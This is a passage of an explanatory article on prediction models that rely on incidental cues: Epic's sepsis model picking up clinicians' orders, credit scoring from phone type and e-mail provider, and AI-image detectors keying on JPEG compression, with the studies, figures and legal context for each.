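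In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher, described two problems with the data Epic used to train its model. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would intervene, using inputs that included some of their actions.

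Singh was on the team that ran the first large independent test. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) evaluated version 1 on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, using a definition of sepsis closer to the official US definitions. They excluded scores from after sepsis began. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model triggered alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis.

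The alert flagged the remaining 843 cases. In 660 of them, staff were giving the patient timely antibiotics anyway, so only 183 involved a patient who had not received them in time. Singh thought the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. He did not accuse Epic of a faulty calculation.

### Moving the cut-off back to the first order

The 2021 test left out predictions made after the onset of sepsis, but clinicians often act before a patient formally meets the criteria. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore tried earlier cut-offs. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. Their signs that a clinician had recognized the problem were the first orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which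 looks for bacteria) and a lactate test (which can show that tissues are short of oxygen). In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

The researchers gave each hospitalization the highest score the model had produced before the cut-off. They then moved the cut-off, leaving the model and its scores unchanged.

In an invented example, a patient's score is 4 in the morning. At 11:00 a doctor orders antibiotics and the score rises to 13, and at noon the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. A second patient never develops sepsis and has a highest score of 5. The model correctly ranks the first patient higher with a cut-off at noon, 13 to 5, but ranks that patient lower with a cut-off at 11:00, 4 to 5. If falling blood pressure had already raised the first patient's score to 13 by 10:30, the model would have ranked the two correctly with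 either cut-off.

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Also before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Also before an order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Also before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Also before an order for a blood culture or lactate test | 0.49 |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 |

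Before clinicians showed any sign of recognizing sepsis, the model did no better than guessing. At the hospital's alert threshold, it caught 20% of the cases, and 5% of its alerts were correct. Because 4.9% of all hospitalizations involved sepsis, an alert at that stage gave staff almost no information. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

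An earlier cut-off removes both the order and the later hours, when the patient is usually sicker and the record is fuller. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of recognition and 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. If 0.09 of that drop came from losing the later hours, as in the comparison model, the other 0.06 came from losing the clinicians' orders. This split is only a rough guide because the models differ in other ways.

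The cut-off also doesn't show which input was responsible. Kamran and colleagues suspect the antibiotic orders, which Epic had included as an input. Yet of the four single orders, the blood culture produced the largest drop, perhaps because clinicians tend to order one when their suspicion is strong and other orders follow. Deleting one order from the record and rerunning the model would settle the question, but Epic's model is proprietary. The cause matters less to a hospital deciding whether to use the alerts, because version 1's scores were uninformative before clinicians recognized sepsis.

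### Epic's reply

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the same model in clinical use and reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. They had also reported that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, without an increase in antibiotic use.

The mortality figure is weak evidence. It comes from comparing a period before the alerts with one after, and Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that it relied on billing codes. A hospital that starts paying more attention to sepsis may also diagnose more of the mild cases, which lowers the death rate among sepsis patients even if no additional patients survive.

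The antibiotic figure has better support, from a randomized trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* gives the results for 598 emergency patients with sepsis. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with an alert in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days against 22.5).

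This is consistent with the Michigan result. A doctor who orders a lactate test has begun to suspect sepsis but may not yet have given antibiotics, and an alert sent to a pharmacist can speed up the first dose even if the doctor's order triggered the alert. The trial tested the alert and the message together, so it can't show how much the model contributed. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study by Burgin and others in which version 1 did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

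### What changed in version 2

Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reported that Epic said it began work on a new model in February 2021, before the 2021 validation appeared. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* cited internal documents showing that Epic was reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and recommending that hospitals train it on their own data.

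| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 2018 | 2022 |
| Type | logistic regression with fixed weights | many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones |
| Inputs | 50, including medication orders | 66, with less reliance on antibiotic orders |
| Sepsis cases in training | from billing codes | from Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition |
| Start of sepsis | when a clinician intervened | when the patient met Sepsis-3 |
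| Training data | three health systems | three health systems, then usually the hospital's own |

Version 2's inputs still include some clinician actions, which Dutta and colleagues list as medication administration and procedures. Because Epic changed the inputs, the definition and the training data together, comparing the two versions can't show which change mattered most.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. All four had adapted version 2 to their own patients. The researchers repeated the test that version 1 had failed, moving the time cut-off back to when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

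| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before clinician recognition | Median lead over clinicians | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 35 | 20% |

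The earlier cut-off now reduces performance by at most 0.03. The lead times are calculated only from correct alerts, and in Oregon a quarter of those gave essentially no advance warning. Still, most patients whom version 2 correctly flagged had a high score before anyone placed one of the three orders.

Michigan's 0.80 is not directly comparable with the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues found there, because the two studies counted different patients. Kamran and colleagues included only people admitted to the hospital. The 2026 study added everyone who came to the emergency department, many of whom went home within hours and were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues show how much this can matter. In their study of version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, the AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those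 admitted through the emergency department. The AUC for all patients also reflects how well the score separates people who go home from people who stay, which the emergency doctors do anyway.

It is fairer to compare the two versions on the same patients, as the four-system study did. Before patients met the sepsis criteria, version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site, both in that period and before clinicians recognized sepsis. The improvement is real, but smaller than the jump from 0.47 to 0.80 suggests.

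Version 2's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded from these results patients who developed sepsis within that hour without one. This removed between 9.8% (Emory) and 30.1% (Michigan) of sepsis cases. Moving the cut-off to three kinds of order removes the most obvious signs of suspicion, but earlier ones may remain in the record, such as a blood count, which a clinician has to order, or more frequent checks of vital signs.

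### A definition that includes the doctor's response

The definition of sepsis poses a harder problem. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records, a patient counts as having sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected only if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspects therefore can't be counted as a case, and if version 2 flagged that patient, the study would record a false alarm. The results before clinician recognition show that the score often rises hours before clinicians act, but they can't show whether it finds patients whom clinicians would otherwise have missed.

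Under this definition, the alerts can also affect the results used to judge them. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which helps the patient meet Sepsis-3 and makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but sepsis rates at the four systems did not change when version 2 arrived, and all four had already been using version 1 alerts.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the feedback by running version 2 without showing clinicians its scores. They followed 198,494 encounters in 2024 and evaluated the same scores against three definitions of sepsis.

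| Definition | Main use | Start of sepsis | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | research; training of version 2 | culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | hospital quality reports | abnormal vital signs or blood counts, with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health surveillance | culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 |

They too moved the cut-off back to the first culture or antibiotic order, and the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. That result means little, because under their version of Sepsis-3 the illness starts at the culture or the antibiotics, so the ordinary cut-off was already in almost the same place. SEP-1 is a more informative test because its starting point comes from measurements of the patient. The AUC for SEP-1 fell only slightly, which is better evidence that version 2 responds to the patient's condition.

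When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but a measure of how often alerts are right rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Both would happen if the analysis dropped patients who never had a lactate test, leaving a sicker group in which sepsis is more common and harder to pick out. Wong and colleagues, who kept patients without a lactate order in the comparison, saw a drop of at most 0.02 at the same cut-off. The change in patients is therefore a likelier explanation than a repeat of version 1's failure, though the published figures aren't enough to be sure.

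### Results that depend on the hospital and the method

The threshold score for catching 60% of sepsis cases ranges from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so one hospital can't simply use another's. Performance also varies within a hospital. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is at high risk.

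The way researchers count predictions can matter even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. Using each patient's highest score, much as the other studies did, they got an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then checked, hour by hour through each stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

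Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis mostly leave within hours, so they have little time to reach a high score. The hourly method also compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, so the model's AUC doesn't rise simply because sepsis usually appears soon after arrival. This may be one reason the other two studies, which also scored individual predictions, found higher AUCs, of 0.75 to 0.85, over similar periods. Another may be that their hospitals had trained the model locally.

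There is still little evidence that the alerts help patients. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compares 14,254 hospital stays from the first four months of alerts at one health system with 86,884 earlier stays. Inpatient mortality was 1.21%, while a model trained on the earlier stays predicted 1.82% without the alerts. Long stays and antibiotic use were also below the predicted rates. But the study had no comparison group from the same months, so its estimate of the alerts' effect includes any other changes that improved outcomes. Inpatient deaths were a third lower than predicted. Since sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths nationally, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all sepsis-related deaths to explain the difference, which suggests that something else changed as well.

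## Credit scores built from phone type, e-mail provider and time of purchase

Some lenders use incidental cues on purpose, whereas nobody at Epic or its hospitals set out to score patients by their doctors' suspicions. When someone orders a lamp from a phone at two in the morning, the shop can record the device and the hour and use them to decide whether to offer credit, even though the customer didn't mean either to reveal anything about unpaid bills. Unlike the lender, the applicant usually doesn't know which cues the model uses.

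In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, which amounts to a short loan. If a customer ignored three reminders, the shop passed the debt to a collection agency, and the researchers counted a default. About 1% of purchases ended in default. For 254,819 of the purchases, the shop also had the customer's credit bureau score, based on bank loans, past payments and similar records.

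The shop combined this score with ten facts about the customer's visit, which the researchers call a digital footprint. If the predicted chance of default was above 10%, the customer could not pay by invoice. The table shows default rates among customers who had a bureau score.

| What the shop recorded | Lower default rate | Higher default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Device | desktop, 0.74% | phone, 2.14% |
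| Operating system | iOS, 1.07% | Android, 1.79% |
| E-mail provider | T-Online, 0.51% | Yahoo, 1.96% |
| Route to the shop's site | link from a partner such as a price-comparison site, 0.64% | paid advertisement, 1.11% |
| Time of purchase | 6 p.m. to midnight, 0.85% | midnight to 6 a.m., 1.97% |
| Do-not-track setting | on, 0.88% | off, 0.94% |
| Customer's name in the e-mail address | yes, 0.82% | no, 1.24% |
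| Number in the e-mail address | no, 0.84% | yes, 1.41% |
| Name or address typed in lowercase | no, 0.84% | yes, 2.14% |
| Mistake in first typing the e-mail address | no, 0.88% | yes, 5.09% |

Berg and colleagues equate the gap in default rates between Android and iOS users with the gap between customers with a median bureau score and those at the 80th percentile. The comparison seems to hold only as a ratio. Android users defaulted 1.7 times as often as iOS users, and customers in the middle fifth of bureau scores defaulted about 1.6 times as often as those near the 80th percentile (0.68% against roughly 0.43%). In percentage points, the gap between the operating systems is almost three times as wide as the gap between the bureau-score groups.

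### As accurate as the credit bureau

The researchers fitted one model on the bureau score, one on the footprint and one on both, and tested each on customers whose data had not been used to fit it. They then refitted the models on purchases up to February 2016 and used them to predict defaults from August onwards.

| Inputs | AUC on the data used for fitting | AUC on held-out customers | AUC on later customers |
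|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau score | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.691 |
| Footprint | 0.696 | 0.688 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.736 | 0.728 | 0.739 |

The footprint predicted default at this shop as well as the bureau score did, and the two together did better than either alone because they overlap little (their correlation is about 0.1). At least for later customers of the same business, the footprint isn't the kind of shortcut that failed in the hip-fracture study.

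It is less certain how well the footprint works for other kinds of loan. Wang (2019), discussing the paper, called the evidence convincing but raised minor issues about sample selection and longer-term loans. The sample contains only people to whom the shop had already granted credit, partly based on their footprint, and Berg and colleagues expect this to understate how well the footprint works. For longer loans, they have indirect evidence from 17,646 purchases by customers who later returned to the shop. When the footprint had predicted a higher risk than the bureau score, the bureau score tended to fall afterwards.

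### Is the phone a stand-in for income?

Defenders of these variables argue that a phone or an e-mail account is an easily collected proxy for facts a lender may legitimately consider, above all income. Berg and colleagues cite earlier research in which owning an iOS device was one of the best predictors of a top-quarter income. T-Online e-mail addresses come with a telecoms package that appeals to richer households.

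The shop had no income data, so the researchers could not directly test whether the footprint was a proxy for income. Instead they separated the variables that cost money to change (the device, and whether the e-mail service is paid) from the rest. The first group alone gave an AUC of 0.610, and the second gave 0.674. Most of the footprint's predictive power therefore came from variables such as typing mistakes and the hour of purchase, which are unlikely to measure income.

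Default rates by device don't simply track income either. Mac users defaulted about as often as Windows users (0.69% against 0.74%), although Macs usually cost more. iPhone users defaulted on 1.80% of orders, more than twice the rate for Windows desktops. Low income among iPhone owners probably doesn't explain the gap between phone and desktop orders. A lender that wants to know an applicant's income can ask for a payslip, which a well-paid owner of a cheap phone could provide.

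### Who gained and lost credit

The shop began using the footprint on October 19, 2015. For most smaller orders, it introduced the bureau score on the same day, so their effects can't be separated. For another group, mainly orders above €1,100, it already used the bureau score, so only the footprint was new. The table compares the six weeks before and after the change for that group.

| Bureau score | Defaults before | Defaults after | Offered an invoice before | Offered an invoice after |
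|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 3.62% | 2.33% | 39.0% | 40.1% |
| High | 0.84% | 0.88% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| Medium | 1.82% | 2.14% | 85.2% | 87.7% |
| Low | 6.33% | 3.75% | 31.6% | 27.5% |
| None | 11.65% | 6.44% | 10.1% | 9.6% |

Defaults fell by 36% while the shop offered credit to about the same share of people, so it must have been choosing different people. The change applied to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, but there was no similar drop around the same date a year later.

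The evidence that footprints help people without a credit file is weaker than the footprint's accuracy suggests. On held-out data, the footprint predicted default about as well for them (an AUC of 0.684) as for everyone else (0.688), but the share of them who were offered an invoice did not rise. Before it used the footprint, the shop had accepted some of these customers based on the average creditworthiness of their neighborhood. The shop considered the resulting default rate unsustainable, so Berg and colleagues argue that without the footprint these people would probably have had no credit at all. That is plausible, but it relies on the shop's account of what it would have done. The data show only that the shop chose better among people without a file.

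Other companies were using similar data by about 2018, according to Berg and colleagues. The Swedish payments company Klarna used the time of day in its scoring model and collected the customer's e-mail provider, device type and operating system to decide which payment methods to offer. Admiral, a British car insurer, charged drivers with Hotmail addresses more, saying that some e-mail domains were associated with more accidents. The credit-scoring firm LenddoEFL even used a phone's battery life. Firms seldom disclose exactly what goes into their scores, so current practice is hard to establish.

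### Protected traits

A phone or an e-mail provider may also stand in for age, sex, ethnicity or another legally protected trait. Berg and colleagues added age, sex, region and the type of purchase to their model, and the weights on the digital footprint variables barely changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association with age was 0.16 for the e-mail provider, 0.12 for the device and 0.20 for the bureau score, so the bureau score isn't neutral with respect to age. German bureaus may also use traits such as age and sex that US law keeps out of credit scores.

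This shows that the footprint does not predict default merely by revealing age or sex, but a lender using it could still refuse some groups more often than others. Suppose 60% of applicants in one ethnic group and 30% in another use Android phones, and a lender refuses every Android user. The lender then refuses the first group twice as often. If Android users in both groups default at the same rate, adding ethnicity to the model would change nothing, and a test like the one above would miss the difference in refusals. The shop's data did not include ethnicity, religion or disability, so the study could not check for unequal refusals on those grounds.

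In the United States, the usual legal objection to such a rule is *disparate impact*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes this in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) as liability for practices that look neutral but adversely affect a protected group. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, published a regulation under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims, as the law firm Husch Blackwell explains in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The regulation took effect on July 21. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing such claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

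The courts may still reject the CFPB's changes. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29, 2026 to overturn them. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, but the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Deliberate discrimination remains illegal nationwide, but a lender that uses phone type only because it predicts default may not intend to discriminate.

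### What a refused applicant can find out

US lenders that refuse credit must still either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, according to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* from America's Credit Unions. Lenders must give the principal reasons under Regulation B, the CFPB's rule for applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low.

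A lender could probably give "type of device" as a reason for denying credit if the device really was one of the main factors. The CFPB's official commentary requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even when its connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, and gives the age of a car as an example. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted, so an applicant could receive a lawful notice that lists the device and still not know which device would have been better. The lender also has to know its own reasons, which is easy with a short list of weights and much harder with a language model.

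The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists two circulars on refusal notices that the agency withdrew in May 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, one had warned lenders that they could not use the complexity or opacity of their technology as an excuse. The duty to give reasons does not depend on that guidance, and NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the CFPB did not question the documents' content when it withdrew them. The 2026 rule also left the duty unchanged, and none of the three changes that Greenberg Traurig lists in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* (2026) concerns reasons for refusal.

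EU law requires more explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Where such decisions are allowed, people can generally ask for human review and contest the result. They can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. Having to pay for a lamp in advance may not be significant enough to trigger these rights.

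Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025, it ruled in favor of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

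A counterfactual audit of a single application would recalculate the applicant's risk with a different device. In Berg and colleagues' model that combines the digital footprint with the credit bureau score, ordering from an Android phone instead of a Windows desktop multiplies the odds of default by 2.6. An applicant with a predicted risk of 11% on the phone would have a risk of 4.6% on the desktop, well under the shop's limit of 10%. Telling the applicant about this difference might satisfy the court, but citing only "device type" probably would not.

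The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026, adds a right to an explanation and human review of automated credit assessments. It also requires lenders to base those assessments on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A customer's e-mail provider would be hard to classify as any of these. However, the directive exempts some interest-free invoices with short payment periods, which may include the furniture shop's.

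### Once applicants know

When a lender explains a refusal to one applicant, later applicants can also learn what to change. Berg and colleagues take the steady AUC on later customers as a sign that people had not learned to game the footprint. But the data cover only 14 months, and shoppers probably had little reason to suspect that their e-mail address mattered. The study therefore can't show how well the footprint would work once its use was widely known.

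Borrowers could easily change some of these signals. Opening a new e-mail account takes minutes, while buying an iPhone costs money and giving up late-night shopping takes self-control. The researchers found predictive power both in choices that people make once, such as their device and e-mail address (an AUC of 0.649), and in what they do at each purchase, such as when they buy and how they type (0.623). If everyone switched to a low-risk e-mail provider, the choice of provider would no longer help predict default. If only the more careful borrowers switched, it could still do so, because switching would itself be a sign of carefulness.

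Berg and colleagues worry about how managing a digital footprint would affect people as well as the score. They compare it to wearing an expensive suit to the bank, as people once did, except that it would affect how people shop and write every day. Improving a credit bureau score at least involves handling money prudently.

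## Image models that read the file format and the camera

A picture's file format is easy to change, and many websites recompress every image people upload, so the format is a poor guide to what an image shows. It has still influenced detectors of AI-generated images, which estimate whether a picture is a photograph or the output of an image generator.

### What JPEG does to a picture

Most photographs online are JPEG files. JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice:

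1. The software separates brightness from color, and often stores the color at half the width and height.
2. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. It rewrites each block as 64 numbers, each giving the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard.
4. It divides each number by the matching entry in a *quantization table* and rounds the result to a whole number.

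Suppose a pattern has a strength of 37. If the table entry is 10, dividing gives 3.7, which rounds to 4, and the program that opens the file multiplies 4 by 10 to get 40. If the entry is 80, the result rounds to 0 and the pattern disappears. The quality setting, usually a number up to 100, scales the table, so a lower quality means larger entries and more loss. The file's header contains the table because a program needs it to rebuild the picture.

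The PNG format stores every pixel exactly. Converting a JPEG to PNG removes the table from the header, but the effects of the rounding stay in the pixels as a metadata trace.

### How detectors learned to recognize compression

Researchers who train a detector of AI-generated images usually take their photographs from existing collections such as ImageNet, whose pictures came from the web as JPEGs, and save the generated images as PNGs. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how this difference in format affects detectors. In all six datasets the paper covers, the generated images were PNGs. The photographs were JPEGs in five of them, and mostly JPEGs converted to PNG in the sixth. Forensic researchers had met a similar problem before. *A Bias Free Training Paradigm for More General AI generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues,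 2025) cites a 2013 study which found that a dataset of tampered and untouched photographs used different JPEG qualities for the two groups.

Grommelt and colleagues trained a standard network on GenImage, a large benchmark that combines ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. When they lightly compressed the test images, at quality 95, average accuracy across the generators was 53.9%, and guessing would give about 50%. Almost all the errors were generated images that the network classified as photographs.

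To rule out the possibility that compression had simply erased the marks that generators leave, the researchers used uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such marks. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.5% of them as real. When the same photographs were compressed, it classified 94.8% correctly at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. This counterfactual audit showed that the detector relied on compression as a sign that an image was real.

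The detectors also responded to image size, which revealed the diagnosis in one mammogram collection. Each generator produces images of a fixed size, while photographs vary in size. Here too, resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels leaves a trace of its original size. A detector trained on 128-pixel images from the generator BigGAN did well on most photographs but poorly on very small ones.

To remove both cues, the researchers built a training set in which photographs and generated images had similar sizes and the same JPEG quality. Average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. But detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images became about 7 points worse at recognizing images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size. The size cue had probably raised their earlier scores on Wukong.

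A common alternative is to compress all the training images by random amounts. Grommelt and colleagues point out that this only partly solves the problem, because the photographs then go through JPEG compression twice and the generated images once, which leaves different traces.

### Two audits from 2026

The problem can also occur when every file is a JPEG. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, combined three openly available detectors and tested them on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces generated by StyleGAN. After a reviewer raised the issue, they checked the headers of the first 250 images in each group. Every photograph had one quantization table, with entries that typically added up to 1,483, and every generated face had another, with a total of 375. A program could sort these 500 images perfectly using only the quantization tables.

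The best detector had an AUC of 0.996 on the faces. On a second set of 80 screenshots it scored 0.456, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The detector may have lost a compression cue, because taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses real and generated images alike, but the subjects and generators were also different. Resaving all the faces with the same compression table and rescoring them would help separate these explanations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not done this.

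The other audit, *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026), began with the odd result that compression seemed to make detection easier. It examined methods that use an existing network without training it on examples of real and generated images. One method passes an image through the part of Stable Diffusion that compresses and rebuilds pictures, then measures how much the image changes. Generated images should change less. On 1,500 images from GenImage, one version of the method had an AUC of 0.740 before compression and 0.762 after compression at quality 50.

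The photographs had already been compressed as JPEGs, so compressing them again initially did less damage than compressing the generated images for the first time. When Zhou and Wang saved every image at quality 95 first, the gain fell from 0.022 to 0.011, so the format difference explains about half of the apparent benefit. The rest came almost entirely from BigGAN, whose images, enlarged from a small size, react unusually to compression.

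This correction changed the methods' scores on otherwise uncompressed images by at most 0.01. Format differences had distorted the claims about robustness much more than the measures of how well the methods told real images from generated ones. This result differs from the one for the trained detectors in the GenImage study, perhaps because these methods had no examples of JPEG photographs and PNG fakes to learn from.

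### Why accuracy can hide the bias

Developers usually test a detector's robustness by compressing all the test images and measuring the loss of accuracy. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, show why this isn't enough. They measure the *score shift* of each image instead:

score shift = score after the change − score before it.

The detector scores each image from 0 (certainly real) to 1 (certainly generated). If compression only destroys evidence, scores for photographs should rise towards 0.5 and scores for generated images should fall towards it, so the average shifts should roughly cancel. If both groups' scores move the same way, the detector uses compression itself as evidence. The researchers add the two average shifts, take the absolute value, and average the result over all compression levels. This gives a sensitivity from 0 to 2.

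They tried the measure on three small detectors that they had trained on differently prepared data.

| Training data | Average shift of photographs | Average shift of generated images | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random compression of both groups | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Only photographs compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Only generated images compressed | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

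Compression leads one of the two biased detectors to classify generated images as real and the other to classify real photographs as fake, but the two would look similar in the usual robustness test.

Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors. Their sensitivities to JPEG were 0.075 for B-Free, 0.150 for RINE, 0.151 for UnivFD, 0.184 for DRCT, 0.275 for SPAI and 1.074 for AIDE. Guillaro and colleagues developed B-Free, making its generated training images from real photographs so that the two groups would match. AIDE is one of the three detectors that Singh and colleagues combined.

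AIDE's accuracy improved under compression, so an ordinary robustness test would not have revealed a problem. Compression lowered its scores by an average of 0.55 for photographs and 0.53 for generated images. Scores can't fall below 0, so the photographs must have averaged at least 0.55 before compression, above the usual 0.5 threshold for calling an image generated. Compression corrected many of those errors but also caused AIDE to classify generated images as real. The version tested was trained on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion images, a combination also found in GenImage, so the difference between JPEG and PNG may be the cause. Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE may instead use fine detail that JPEG alters.

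A detector that is steady under JPEG compression may not be under other changes. WebP, a newer compressed format, affected DRCT, RINE and SPAI more than JPEG did, and stronger WebP compression made DRCT more likely to classify images as generated. Enlarging images raised the scores from UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI, and shrinking them lowered the scores from UnivFD and SPAI. Every detector showed bias under at least one of the changes, which also included rotation and conversion to grayscale.

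Moderate sensitivities to compression are harder to interpret than AIDE's. Suppose a detector gives photographs an average score of 0.05 and generated images 0.60. If compression destroyed all the evidence in the images and moved both groups to 0.5, the shifts would be +0.45 and −0.10, which don't cancel even though the detector had not used compression as a cue. A large shift of both groups in the same direction, as with AIDE, is much stronger evidence that a detector uses compression as a cue.

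Even carefully built test data can contain a hidden format difference. Ricker and colleagues used a benchmark of uncompressed photographs and matching generated images, but had to leave out the images from one generator, Firefly, because they were JPEGs saved as PNGs.

It is hard to tell how far these findings apply to the detectors people use. Anyone can download the six detectors tested with BIAS-ID and the three combined by Singh and colleagues, but the studies don't say which products contain them. Singh and colleagues left out commercial services such as Hive and Reality Defender because the companies disclose neither their models nor their training data. Some evidence suggests that commercial detectors rely on processing traces. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that the accuracy of Hive Moderation and Sightengine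 on AI-edited photographs fell from over 90% to about 55% without a trace that editing software normally leaves across the whole picture. The file formats were the same throughout, so this doesn't show that either service relies on JPEG.

### The camera as a distraction

Many detectors use a general-purpose visual encoder such as CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions. Developers also use these encoders to search for images and recognize objects, and the camera and file format should not matter for either task.

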